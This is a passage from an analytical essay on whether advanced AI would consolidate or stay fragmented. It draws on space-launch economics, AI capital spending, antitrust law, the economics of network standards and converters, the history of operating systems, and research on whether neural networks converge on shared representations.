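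In 2026, the list price of a SpaceX Falcon 9 launch is about $70 million for up to 22.8 tonnes, according to Orbital Radar's *How Much Does It Cost to Launch a Rocket?*. That is about $3,000 per kilogram for a customer who fills the rocket. Contrary Research's *breaking down the orbital launch market*, which takes its figures from SpaceX's filing to go public, gives $2,700 per kilogram for the first Falcon 9 and $1,400 for the larger Falcon Heavy.

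How far the price has fallen depends on the starting point. SpaceX compares its rockets with a historical average of $18,500, while Orbital Radar uses the space shuttle's $54,000. A launch on Falcon 9, the rocket most customers use, is only about two to three times cheaper than Vinge's lower range, or roughly three to five times cheaper after inflation. It has not yet reached his tenfold reduction.

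Even the smaller reduction helped create a new kind of buyer, households that want better Internet access. SpaceX launches its own Starlink satellites and sells Internet access through them, so these households now pay for rockets. Contrary Research reports that, as of July 2025, SpaceX carried 84 percent of the mass that reached orbit each year. People who cite space as a case of stalled technology seldom mention that one company outgrew nearly all the others when progress resumed.

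SpaceX's next rocket, Starship, first reached orbit on September 28, 2026. It completed nearly two orbits even though one of the booster's 33 engines and one of the upper stage's six shut down early (Boyle, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*, 2026). On the next flight, in November, the upper stage spent most of a day in space, released 26 satellites and returned to Texas, where mechanical arms on the launch tower caught it. The booster came down in the sea instead of returning to the tower (Xinhua, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test*, 2026), so SpaceX has still not recovered both parts from one flight. The company claims Starship could eventually lower the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99 percent. If it means 99 percent below the historical average, launching a kilogram would cost about $185.

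Crewed flight to the Moon has restarted too, but much more slowly. In April 2026, four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II and traveled farther from Earth than anyone had before. They did not land or enter lunar orbit, as OPB's *Artemis II astronauts return from moon with a splashdown* (2026) explains. NASA plans another test flight in 2027 and a landing in 2028. If it keeps to that date, the landing will come about 56 years after the previous one.

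Falling launch prices explain only part of this restart, because lunar missions still have essentially one paying customer. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, calculates that Artemis has received about $6 billion a year since 2017, while Apollo's funding peaked at about $42 billion a year in today's money. He describes Artemis's funding as "a casual stroll turned into a jog". NASA also lost about a fifth of its staff in 2025.

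The space program therefore shows that a feasible technology can stall for decades if its buyer has a limited political goal and reaches it. Development can resume when costs fall or another buyer appears, so this history is not evidence that a technology without a buyer stays stalled forever.

### AI spending beside Apollo's

Good thought no one would pay more than £100 million for an ultraintelligent machine, which was about $280 million in 1965, or roughly $3 billion today. At the start of 2026, Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Google's parent company Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Most of this was for data centers and their chips, although Amazon's figure also covers its warehouses. Together, the three companies planned to spend well over a hundred times Good's limit, adjusted for inflation.

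Revenue has also grown quickly. In *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), Benjamin Todd put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July, meaning they would earn that much in a year at July's rate. Professional forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

Dreier calculated in *A new accounting for Apollo* that a program taking the same share of national output as Apollo would have cost $641 billion in 2019. That is about 3 percent of one year's output, spread over 14 years.

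| What | When | Sum | Rough share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, peak year | 1966 | $42 billion (2025 dollars) | 0.4% |
| Apollo, whole program | 1960–1973 | $309 billion (2025 dollars) | 0.2% a year |
| Artemis, average year | since 2017 | $6 billion (inflation-adjusted) | 0.02% |
| Capital spending planned by Amazon, Alphabet and Meta | 2026 | $490–520 billion | 1.6% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | July 2026 | $100 billion | 0.3% |

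These three companies planned to spend more in one year than the whole Apollo program cost. As a share of the economy, their planned spending was about four times Apollo's at its peak. The last two rows overlap, because AI laboratories spend much of their revenue on renting data centers from companies like these. Still, Sterling's claim that no powerful group wanted to provoke a singularity has become hard to defend, because all three companies are paying for machines that might end the human era, even if none of them may want that outcome.

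AI also differs from Apollo in ways that make a similar stall less likely. Apollo had nothing to sell after seven years of work, and very little after it succeeded. An AI company can sell each model while it develops the next one, which solves the problem Good saw of raising money for a machine that didn't exist yet. Its customers also don't share a single goal that, once met, would leave them all with no reason to buy. A hospital that has finished automating its billing may want help with diagnosis, and even if the hospital is satisfied, a bank can still have uses for AI.

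The other difference is that AI can make its own development cheaper. A Saturn V could not help design its successor, but METR credited AI with most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Launch prices stayed flat for a quarter of a century partly because few people were working to lower them, whereas AI does some of the work of lowering its own costs.

### What could still go wrong with the money

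AI still depends partly on outside capital, and the amount it needs depends on how fast revenue grows. Suppose a laboratory has revenue of $50 billion this year and spends $100 billion, and its spending grows by half every year. If its revenue doubles every year, it needs $125 billion from investors and breaks even in the fourth year. If revenue grows by 75 percent a year instead, it needs about $291 billion and breaks even in the sixth year. If revenue grows only as fast as spending, the laboratory never breaks even and the gap keeps widening.

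Growth of 75 percent a year would be very fast for almost any other business, but here it more than doubles the amount that investors have to supply. Investors might refuse even while the technology is improving and customers like it. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta are safer because they can pay for much of their construction with income from shopping, cloud computing and advertising, but their shareholders could also lose patience.

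Government money could be the part of AI spending most like the spending on Apollo. A state that pays for AI to beat a rival may lose interest once it believes it has won or concludes that it can't.

The effects of a bust depend on what is left over. Several telecommunications companies went bankrupt after laying too much fiber-optic cable in the 1990s, but the cable stayed in the ground and later owners used it cheaply. The end of Apollo was more damaging because the production line closed and the skilled workers left. An AI bust would probably fall between the two. Chips go out of date within several years, and teams break up, but a trained model is a file that anyone with the right hardware can keep running. A bust might delay a singularity by some years, but a delay as long as the one in lunar flight seems unlikely unless customers stopped finding the existing models useful.

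A bust could even bring a *unified* singularity closer. The companies with the most cash could buy failed competitors' data centers, hire their researchers and take over their customers, leaving fewer, larger systems. Anyone who argues that economic trouble will keep AI fragmented has to explain why the stronger companies wouldn't absorb the weaker ones.

### Paying for better AI and paying to join it

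Nearly all the money in the table goes to making AI more capable or running more of it, and very little goes to connecting one company's model to another's. The incentive argument is much weaker than it looked in 2013 as a claim about building AI, but it could still be right about connecting separate systems.

Companies might leave their systems unconnected even when connecting them would be worthwhile. Suppose two AI companies have 100 million customers between them and earn a profit of $100 a year on each, and customers rarely switch because of lock-in. Suppose also that engineers could connect the two systems, which would give every customer $20 more value each year and let them move freely between the systems.

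The companies could charge $20 more for the better service. But easy switching would force them to compete harder, and if that cut their prices by $30, each customer would bring in $90 instead of $100. Customers would gain $3 billion a year and the companies would lose $1 billion, so the companies would have no reason to do the work despite the net benefit of $2 billion.

If the two companies merged instead, the single owner could join the systems and charge the extra $20 without facing new competition, so it would gain the whole $2 billion. Lock-in therefore discourages companies from opening their systems to each other, but it makes buying the other company more attractive. A small company with few customers to lose may still want compatibility with a large one, although the large one may refuse.

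Trade secrets have a similar effect. Anthropic removed details from METR's assessment because they might help other developers, and the large laboratories' terms of service generally forbid customers from using a model's answers to build a competing one. A laboratory that closely integrated its system with a rival's would expose the methods that keep it ahead. Teams within one company can share those methods without giving up that lead.

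### What the law discourages

Antitrust law also affects how AI companies can cooperate. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

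The suit is about slowing down, not about connecting systems, and its claims are only allegations. But if public statements can lead to a lawsuit, company lawyers will be nervous about a private plan to pool models or divide up research. Congress could change this by passing an exemption, but most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

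Under American antitrust law, two rivals that fix prices can face criminal charges, but a parent company and a subsidiary it wholly owns count as one party, so their cooperation isn't treated as a conspiracy. Companies that want to coordinate closely therefore have a legal reason to merge first. Regulators can try to block a merger that would substantially reduce competition, and they would almost certainly examine one between two of the leading AI laboratories.

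Companies can join their systems in some ways and still compete. Rivals can usually agree on a technical standard that others are free to adopt, and competition authorities sometimes order a dominant company to open its system. The law therefore restricts common ownership more than open exchange, even though companies have the strongest incentive to seek common ownership and often have reason to avoid open exchange. These incentives and laws make a few large, separate systems more likely than a single one, at least while governments enforce the law and no company gets far enough ahead to win without buying others.

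### Who would pay for a connection

Customers are the most obvious source of money for joining systems. A business that uses one company's model to write programs and another's to answer customers wants the two to work on the same files. It wants a connection, which is much less than a merger, and it benefits when the suppliers remain rivals because it can threaten to leave. Since 2025, Microsoft has offered models from both OpenAI and Anthropic in its Copilot assistant, which gives it a choice of suppliers without combining the models into one system.

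AI companies also share infrastructure. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and Google is its supplier, part owner and competitor. One data center may hold models from several laboratories, but its owner has good reason to keep them separate, because no laboratory would rent space where its competitors could read its secrets. Shared infrastructure would matter more if the owner of the chips favored its own model and cut off the others.

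Mergers can save a lot of money because laboratories duplicate one another's work. If five laboratories each spend $10 billion to train similar models, a single owner could train one model and save $40 billion. Google did something like this in 2023, when it combined Google Brain and DeepMind, two laboratories it already owned. The new group developed a common family of models, Gemini, rather than trying to connect the large language models that the two laboratories had built separately.

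An owner of two incompatible systems can often avoid the supposedly enormous cost of joining them by keeping the better one, or building a new one, and retiring the rest. The owner then mostly needs to move the customers and the researchers. Some mergers don't reduce the number of competing AI laboratories, though. When SpaceX bought the AI company xAI in February 2026, it joined a laboratory to a rocket business, so the number of competing laboratories stayed the same.

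Governments are the most likely to pay for a connection that has no commercial purpose. The American and Soviet governments did so in July 1975, when an Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soyuz. The spacecraft had incompatible docking equipment, and their crews breathed different air at different pressures, so NASA built a module that served as both an adapter and an airlock. The module worked, and the crews visited each other for about two days. Both governments wanted a symbol of better relations, but once they had it, they stopped paying, and American and Russian spacecraft did not dock again for 20 years.

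NASA's current lunar program includes two landers, one from SpaceX and one from Blue Origin. NASA will test how its Orion capsule docks with both on Artemis III in 2027, according to Scientific American's *NASA unveils ambitious new moon base plans*. It will not choose between them until testing shows which is the obvious choice, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). Both landers must be able to dock with Orion, but they don't need to be compatible with each other, and NASA would lose its alternative if the two companies merged.

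## Whether incompatible technologies stay apart: the record of operating systems

Operating systems have never merged into one, as skeptics point out, but most can exchange messages, files and web pages because they follow shared standards. In a few markets, one system has replaced nearly all its rivals. Economists have studied why some incompatible technologies merge and others don't, and they explain the difference more by who benefits than by engineering.

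### Why one standard sometimes wins

In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), Katz and Shapiro described network effects less direct than the telephone's. A popular computer attracts more software, and a popular car is easier to get repaired. The size of a network depends on compatibility. If two telephone companies connect their lines, all their customers belong to one network; otherwise, each company has its own.

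In their model, customers correctly guess how large each network will be before they buy. In an invented example of how much these guesses matter, two firms sell similar products that cost nothing to make. The most eager customer would pay $10 for a product with no other users, and each dollar off the price brings in another million customers. A network of 6 million people adds $8 to the product's value to each user, 12 million adds $14, and 18 million adds $17.

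| Situation | Customers | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible, customers expect an even split | 6 million each | $6 | $36 million each |
| Incompatible, customers expect one firm to dominate | 12 million and none | $12 | $144 million and none |
| Compatible | 9 million each | $9 | $81 million each |

The first two outcomes have the same products, costs and tastes and differ only in what customers expect. If everyone expects one firm to dominate, the other would have to pay people $2 each to take its product.

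Compatibility would cost the dominant firm $63 million in profit. Customers would gain $90 million and the excluded firm $81 million, but those gains give the dominant firm no reason to accept compatibility. Katz and Shapiro found more generally that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when society would benefit, and that firms with small networks tend to favor it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth. Two equal rivals would both gain from compatibility in this example, unlike the two AI companies in the previous section, because the model leaves out the stronger competition that easier switching can cause.

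Which technology wins can also depend on chance. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars have just arrived and people may drive on either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road at the right moment, everyone else drives on that side too.

His formal model has two kinds of adopters with opposite tastes, who arrive in random order. In the version Puffert uses as an illustration in *Path Dependence*, the first adopters get a payoff of 10 from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other, and each technology's payoff rises by 1 for every ten people who have already adopted it. Once one technology leads by more than 20 adopters, everyone chooses it from then on, even those whose tastes favor the other. If both tastes are equally common, it takes about 440 adopters on average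 to reach that point. The winner need not be better in any way. But if popularity makes a technology less attractive, as when hydroelectric power runs out of good dam sites, the two share the market.

In Arthur's model, nobody owns or promotes the competing technologies. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that owners can often steer the market away from a bad outcome. In another of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 but gains 3. Left to themselves, adopters all choose A, although B would eventually be worth far more. An owner of B could pay the first 20 adopters a total of 63 to choose it, after which B would need no subsidy. Once B had 90 users and A had none, B would be worth 21 more than A to a new customer, so three sales could repay the whole subsidy.

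Puffert accepts much of this reasoning but points out that it requires somebody to know the payoffs in advance, and with new technologies often nobody does. Foresight also doesn't remove the cost of moving people who have already chosen. Farrell and Saloner (1986) showed in *Installed Base and Compatibility* that the first people to leave an established standard bear most of the cost of being incompatible with everyone else, which can keep a market on an old technology too long. Newcomers may also make the opposite mistake and rush to a new standard without considering the users they strand on the old one.

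*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four ways to reach compatibility: a market fight, negotiation in a standards body, converters, and a decision by a dominant company, customer or government. Negotiation is more likely to produce agreement than a market fight, but it is slower. Converters remove the need to agree on one design.

### What a converter changes

A simplified version of a model in *The Provision of (Two-Way) Converters in the Transition Process* (Choi, 1993) can quantify a converter's effect. A user's benefit is *v* + *b* × (the share of all users that the user can reach), where *v* is the product's value on its own and *b* is the value of being able to reach everybody.

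Suppose *b* is 5. The incumbent product has a *v* of 10 and 90 percent of users. Its rival is better, with a *v* of 13, but has only 10 percent of users. A converter then gives each product's users access to half of the other product's network.

| | Incumbent | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| No converter | 10 + 5 × 0.90 = 14.5 | 13 + 5 × 0.10 = 13.5 |
| Converter | 10 + 5 × 0.95 = 14.75 | 13 + 5 × 0.55 = 15.75 |

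Users would stay with the worse product if there were no converter, but the converter leads them to prefer the better one. Any converter that opened more than a quarter of the other network would have been enough. The converter makes both products more valuable, but the small network gains more, which is one reason the owner of a large network may not want one.

If everyone ranks the products the same way, the rival will eventually take the whole market. Suppose instead that these values of *v* describe only the rival's 10 percent, and that the other 90 percent have the opposite preference, valuing the incumbent at 13 and the rival at 10. Without a converter, the minority gives up its favorite and joins the incumbent. A converter lets the minority keep using the rival, so both products survive and their users are connected.

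That isn't always an improvement. In this example, the average benefit is 17.55 with the converter but would have been 17.7 if the minority had joined the incumbent, because an imperfect converter leaves everyone slightly less well connected than a single network would. Farrell and Saloner (1992), in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, found that converters can make matters worse and that a technology's only supplier may have reason to make conversion expensive. When Atari built a converter so that its customers could play Nintendo games, Nintendo stopped it by asserting its rights over an encryption chip in the game cartridges, as Farrell and Simcoe recount.

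Even when nobody blocks a converter, somebody has to buy it. Choi studied converters that help both groups of users whichever group pays, so each would rather wait for the other to buy. If the users of the old technology end up buying, they wait twice as long as would be best for everyone, because they ignore the benefit to users of the new technology. If the old technology starts with enough users, the newcomers keep paying even after they outnumber the old technology's users.

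Converters can also decide which technology wins. Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn traced this in the history of electricity, in a 1988 study that Choi discusses. Thomas Edison's direct current was hard to send over long distances, while alternating current traveled well but didn't suit the equipment that many city customers already owned. The rotary converter let distant alternating-current plants supply direct-current neighborhoods, so utilities could expand with alternating current without first replacing everyone's motors. Alternating current took over, but New York's utility didn't cut off its last direct-current customer until 2007.

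The number of systems also matters. Connecting every pair of *n* systems takes n(n − 1)/2 translators, a number that grows much faster than the *n* connections needed to link them all to a common standard.

| Systems | Pairwise translators | Connections to one standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1,000 |

Adding one more system to a thousand would take a thousand new translators if every pair needed its own, but only one connection if all the systems shared a standard. This is a strong reason to agree on a standard, though not necessarily on only one. Five groups of 200 systems, each with its own standard, need 1,000 connections plus ten translators between the groups, which is only ten more links than a single standard would need. The savings therefore favor a few standards over hundreds but give little reason to expect one rather than five.

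### Rails that merged and grids that didn't

In the 1870s, North America had six widely used railway gauges, or distances between the rails. Most lines in the American South used five feet, while the standard elsewhere was 4 feet 8½ inches. Where the two gauges met, workers had to unload the freight or lift the cars and change their wheels. On May 31 and June 1, 1886, after months of preparation, crews across the South moved one rail three inches inward along some 13,000 miles of track. The new gauge was 4 feet 9 inches, to match the Pennsylvania Railroad, which was close enough to the standard gauge for the same cars to run on both.

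The Southern railways could do this partly because they already belonged to a cartel that set rates. The economic historian Daniel Gross found that the change moved a lot of freight from steamships to trains but didn't lower rates or increase total shipments, probably because the cartel kept prices up. Congress outlawed such cartels four years later, and antitrust law now discourages the kind of cooperation between competitors that helped make this rapid unification possible.

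In other countries, according to Puffert, different gauges survived where a region's network had grown large and expensive to convert before traffic with its neighbors became important. Australia and Argentina still have three gauges each, and an estimated cost of $5 billion kept Spain from converting to the gauge used in France. Where gauges did merge, the surviving gauge was always one of the earliest, even though engineers today would choose a different one. Many engineers think the standard gauge, which comes from the mining tramway where the early railway builder George Stephenson learned his trade, is too narrow.

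Eastern and western Japan still run their power grids at different frequencies because, in the 1890s, Tokyo bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles per second and Osaka bought American ones that ran at 60. Converter stations connect the two halves, but they could carry only about 1 gigawatt in March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami shut down power plants in the east. Tokyo's utility was roughly 10 gigawatts short and had to impose rolling blackouts, although western Japan had power to spare. Japan has since doubled the converters' capacity and plans to reach 3 gigawatts in the next couple of years, which is still far too little for the two halves to work as a single grid.

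The Southern railways had to move one rail and adjust their wheels, whereas Japan would have to replace or rebuild generators and industrial motors across half the country. Most households would notice no difference, because modern appliances generally work at either frequency. Nobody has enough to gain from a full conversion outside an emergency.

Physical converters are also generally harder to scale than software ones. Every extra gigawatt sent between Tokyo and Osaka requires more equipment, while a program that translates one file format into another costs almost the same whether ten people use it or a billion.

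### Forty years of operating systems

Unix, the ancestor of most of today's operating systems, began at Bell Labs in 1969. AT&T, its owner, licensed the code cheaply to universities, and programmers at Berkeley developed their own version. By the 1980s Sun, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and others were selling versions that differed enough to make moving a program between them tedious. When AT&T and Sun set out to combine the main versions, their competitors feared that Sun would get an unfair advantage, and in 1988 they founded a rival group to develop another Unix.

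A more modest effort that same year did better. The engineering association IEEE published POSIX, a standard set of requests that a program can make of an operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. Each company could carry out those requests in its own way. Programmers could move many programs to another system by recompiling them (using a computer to translate the original code again for the new machine) instead of rewriting them. The US government began to require POSIX in some of its purchases, and Microsoft built limited support for it into Windows NT.

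POSIX preserved variety for a while, but later it probably made commercial versions of Unix easier to replace. Linux, a free system that Linus Torvalds started in 1991, followed most of the standard, so customers could leave an expensive Unix without giving up their software. Linux has since displaced most of the commercial versions. The converter model predicts something like this, since compatibility removes the advantage of having many users, and products then compete on price and quality.

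Rough market shares for 2025, the last full year, differ greatly between kinds of computer. The figures for personal computers and phones come from StatCounter, which counts visits to websites, and those for websites come from W3Techs, which surveys the servers behind them.

| Market | Leader | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Desktops and laptops | Windows, about 70% | macOS, about 15% |
| Smartphones | Android, about 72% | iOS, about 28% |
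| Websites | Linux and other Unix-like systems, about 90% | Windows, about 10% |
| The 500 fastest supercomputers | Linux, 100% | None |

Supercomputers are the clearest counterexample to the skeptics. The first Linux machine entered the list of the 500 fastest in 1998, and since November 2017 every machine on the list has run Linux. Laboratories write much of their own software and can recompile it, so they had little to lose by switching. They can also adapt Linux to unusual hardware without permission, and they do, so their operating systems share a core but are not identical.

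Windows won the desktop through the network effects that Katz and Shapiro described. Programmers wrote for the system with the most users, and users bought the system with the most programs. Farrell and Simcoe call Windows open in one direction and closed in another. Anyone may write a program for it, but that program won't run on a rival system without extra work. Windows had more than 90 percent of the desktop market around 2010. It lost some of that share to Apple, but the growth of phones and tablets was a larger change. If you count them along with desktops, Windows has less than a third of the total.

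Farrell and Simcoe mention the economist Timothy Bresnahan's suggestion that a company with strong network effects is hard to beat directly, so it usually loses its position when technology changes in a neighboring layer. IBM lost control of the personal computer to the suppliers of its software and chips. The web and the smartphone later made it matter less which operating system a desktop computer ran.

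In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist Theodore Modis (2012) used Windows to argue against any singularity. He measured the time between releases and found that Windows XP had lasted longest before its successor appeared. He took XP as the midpoint of an S-shaped curve, expected later versions to have ever shorter lives, and concluded that this growth would end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 went more than six years without a successor, compared with just over five for XP. Release dates are also a poor measure of progress in computing, because they partly reflect a company's marketing and its troubles with earlier versions. Even a correct forecast for Windows would not have covered Linux and Android, where much of the growth occurred.

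Phones settled on two operating systems largely because of the cost of writing apps. If an app would earn $5 million by reaching every phone user and costs $500,000 to adapt to each system, it is worth making only for systems with more than 10 percent of users. Android and iOS exceed that share, but on a third system with 3 percent of users the app would earn only $150,000. Without apps, the third system can't attract users. Microsoft spent years and billions of dollars trying to establish a third system before it gave up.

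The same calculation explains why the second system survives. Once most developers write for both, an iPhone owner loses little by using the less common system, and the two companies can appeal to different tastes and budgets. Phone use is also much more uniform in some places than global averages suggest. About 95 percent of phones in India run Android, while more than half of American phones are iPhones.

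If adapting the app cost $50,000 instead of $500,000, the threshold would fall to 1 percent and supporting the third system would be worthwhile. Cheaper adaptation can therefore lead to more systems.

### What joins them

Users of different operating systems have several ways to work together. A virtual machine is a program that imitates a whole computer, so one operating system can run inside another. IBM offered virtual machines on its mainframes in the early 1970s, and cloud companies now use them to run many customers' systems on the same hardware. Since 2016, Windows has been able to run Linux programs directly. Much of Microsoft's cloud runs Linux, so Microsoft also earns money from a free competitor to Windows, the leading desktop system.

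Web browsers make the operating system almost irrelevant to many tasks. A bank can serve customers on Windows, Android and macOS with one website. But browsers themselves have converged. Google's Chrome has about two-thirds of the market, and in 2020 Microsoft replaced the core of its browser with the open-source code on which Chrome is based. As computers with different operating systems became easier to connect, many of them came to depend on the same browser code.

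The internet's protocols connect machines at a lower layer. Farrell and Simcoe describe TCP/IP as something like a universal converter, because any device that uses it can communicate with any other, whatever physical networks they are on and whatever programs they run. Market choice was only part of why TCP/IP spread. The US Defense Department ordered its research network to switch on January 1, 1983, when only a few hundred computers had to change.

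Changing the common layer again has been much harder. TCP/IP's original addressing system allows about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for today's devices. Engineers published a replacement, IPv6, in the 1990s, but in 2025 only about half of Google's users connected through it. The switch has been slow partly because of a converter, network address translation, which lets all the devices in a home share one public address. This made the shortage bearable and the switch less urgent. Lanier's point about old code that nobody dares to replace seems to apply most strongly to shared code.

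Converters don't remove all the friction, either. Farrell and Simcoe cite research suggesting that device drivers, the programs that translate between an operating system and hardware such as printers, are the most common cause of system failures. They also cite an estimate that a typical laptop uses between 250 and 500 compatibility standards. Somebody had to negotiate each of those standards, impose it, or get it adopted over its rivals.

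### From operating systems to superintelligent ones

The skeptics' favorite example, operating systems, only half supports their case. The systems remained different, but people agreed on standards for the layers where they met, which was enough for billions of machines to work together. Of the four meanings of "unified" set out at the start, this is a limited form of open exchange. Computers pass each other messages and files, but a Windows laptop doesn't learn what an iPhone has learned. There is no singleton, because the engineers who maintain the internet's standards can't order anyone to use them.

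A future with many superintelligent systems could likewise have different designs that communicate through common protocols. The record of operating systems makes that more plausible than a world of isolated machines. It gives much less support to the idea that incompatibility alone would keep several designs in use, because Linux came to run every machine on the supercomputer list once switching was easy and one design suited everybody.

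This history also comes from a period when rewriting software took a great deal of labor. The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines of code. A programmer who finished 10,000 good lines a year would need 4,000 years to replace it, so people built converters and left the old code alone. AI agents have already begun to write operating systems, and a system that could rewrite its own underlying software quickly and reliably would not have to keep old code for this reason. It might adopt a competitor's design, or replace both with a better one.

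Cheap rewriting could also help systems stay separate, though. If each translator cost $1 million, connecting every pair among a thousand systems would cost about $500 billion, while connecting each system to a common standard would cost $1 billion. That difference gives almost everyone a reason to agree on a standard. If machines could write each translator for $100, connecting every pair would cost about $50 million, and owners who disliked the standard could easily afford to ignore it.

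Owners could still refuse to connect their systems. Nintendo's engineers had the skill to make their games run on an Atari machine, and a more capable programmer would not have changed the company's decision. People also made every choice in the history of operating systems, from AT&T's licenses to a laboratory's decision to install Linux. A superintelligent system that could choose its own connections, as no operating system ever could, might weigh the drawbacks quite differently from its owner.

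## Whether AI systems can share knowledge and work together

Neural networks have no agreed format for storing what they learn. Each develops its own during training, and another network can't use it directly. By contrast, operating systems that can't run each other's programs can usually still open each other's files, because engineers agreed on the file formats. AI systems can get around the lack of a shared format by exchanging text, and AI agents can now rewrite some of the ordinary software that makes systems incompatible. The strength of the incompatibility argument therefore depends on whether it concerns internal knowledge, communication or software.

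### How a network stores a concept

A neural network turns each word, picture or passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them. Researchers call this vector a representation or an embedding. The numbers work like coordinates on a map, and training tends to put similar things close together. In this invented example, two networks use only two numbers for each concept:

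| Concept | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Wolf | (3, 2) | (−2, 3) |
| Teapot | (1, −3) | (3, 1) |

Network B's word vectors are Network A's rotated by 90 degrees. In both networks, "dog" is therefore 1 unit from "wolf" and about 4.5 units from "teapot". But if Network A sends its vector for "dog" to Network B, that vector represents "teapot" in Network B.

Real networks end up with different maps because training starts from random numbers and rewards only the final answer. A rotated map works just as well, as long as the later parts of the network rotate with it. Networks also differ in their training data, how they split up text, and how many numbers they use. These differences were the reason for Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that AIs of different designs could hardly trade knowledge.

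If two networks' maps differed only by a rotation, a converter would be easy to build, since a few matching words would be enough to work out the angle. Building one would be much harder if the maps also differed in which things were near each other.

### Do networks draw the same map?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and more capable. The name refers to Plato's view that an ideal reality lies behind what people perceive. A photograph of an apple and a sentence about it come from the same world, so networks that learn enough from either images or text should form similar models of that world.

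"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. It then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, it listed the other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly, did the same for the caption with the language model, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. Better language models matched the vision models more closely.

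But the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. If each list has ten neighbors, as in a later repetition of the experiment, this means fewer than two neighbors match. With about a thousand pictures, chance would give a score of about 0.01, so the networks clearly have something in common, but most of their neighbors differ. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining difference was noise or real.

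They had a plausible explanation for convergence. Fewer internal arrangements work for a thousand tasks than for one, so general-purpose models have fewer ways to differ. They also listed exceptions. A picture can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a system that only predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that only steers cars. If they are right, a world of general models would be easier to unify than Szabo's world of specialists.

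*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two flaws in how researchers had measured convergence. Some similarity scores rise when vectors get longer, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a lucky match, while two with 40 layers each give 1,600. Larger models could therefore look more alike just because they were larger.

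To correct for this, they paired each picture with a random caption, measured how much similarity remained, and counted only similarity above what shuffled data would normally produce. They applied the test to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction reduced the correlation between one common measure of overall similarity and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the overlap between neighbors stayed near 0.85.

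The researchers concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them or in the overall arrangement. Similarly, two tourists might agree that the museum is next to the station and still draw very different maps of the city.

Their result about the whole map is still disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can make the trend vanish because of how it treats the best match among many layers, so networks might still be converging on a global map. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

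Researchers disagree partly about what counts as "the same" map. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge the hypothesis until researchers specify this. Suppose you compare two networks on 500 passages, and each vector has 768 numbers. If you can stretch, rotate and skew one map in any way that keeps straight lines straight, you can almost always make it fit the other perfectly, even if the networks have nothing in common. But hardly any two networks will pass if every distance has to match exactly.

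The strongest evidence against joining two AI systems concerns their reasoning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models were similar mainly in the layers that process the input, and this similarity did not extend to the steps that turn it into a decision. They were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained models with random parameters scored 0.864 for similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. This suggests that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared design, and that training makes them less alike.

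### Translation without a dictionary

A converter can work between two networks even if they only partly agree on how to represent text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called vec2vec, which translates one network's text embeddings into another's without training on any text embedded by both. This is a little like learning to translate between French and Japanese from unrelated books in each language.

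They gave vec2vec a million short passages in the first network's vectors and a million different passages in the second's. It moves both sets into a shared space and out again, and training pushes it toward three goals:

- A second program, trained to spot fakes, should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones.
- A vector translated to the other map and back should return to where it started.
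- Passages that were similar before translation should still be similar afterward.

The researchers then translated new passages and checked whether each translation was closest to its correct match among up to 8,192 candidates. The results below are for networks built on different underlying models.

| Material | Correct matches, worst to best pair |
|---|---|
| Answers from Wikipedia, similar to the training text | 82–100% |
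| Tweets (800 candidates) | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% |
| To or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images | 0–72% |

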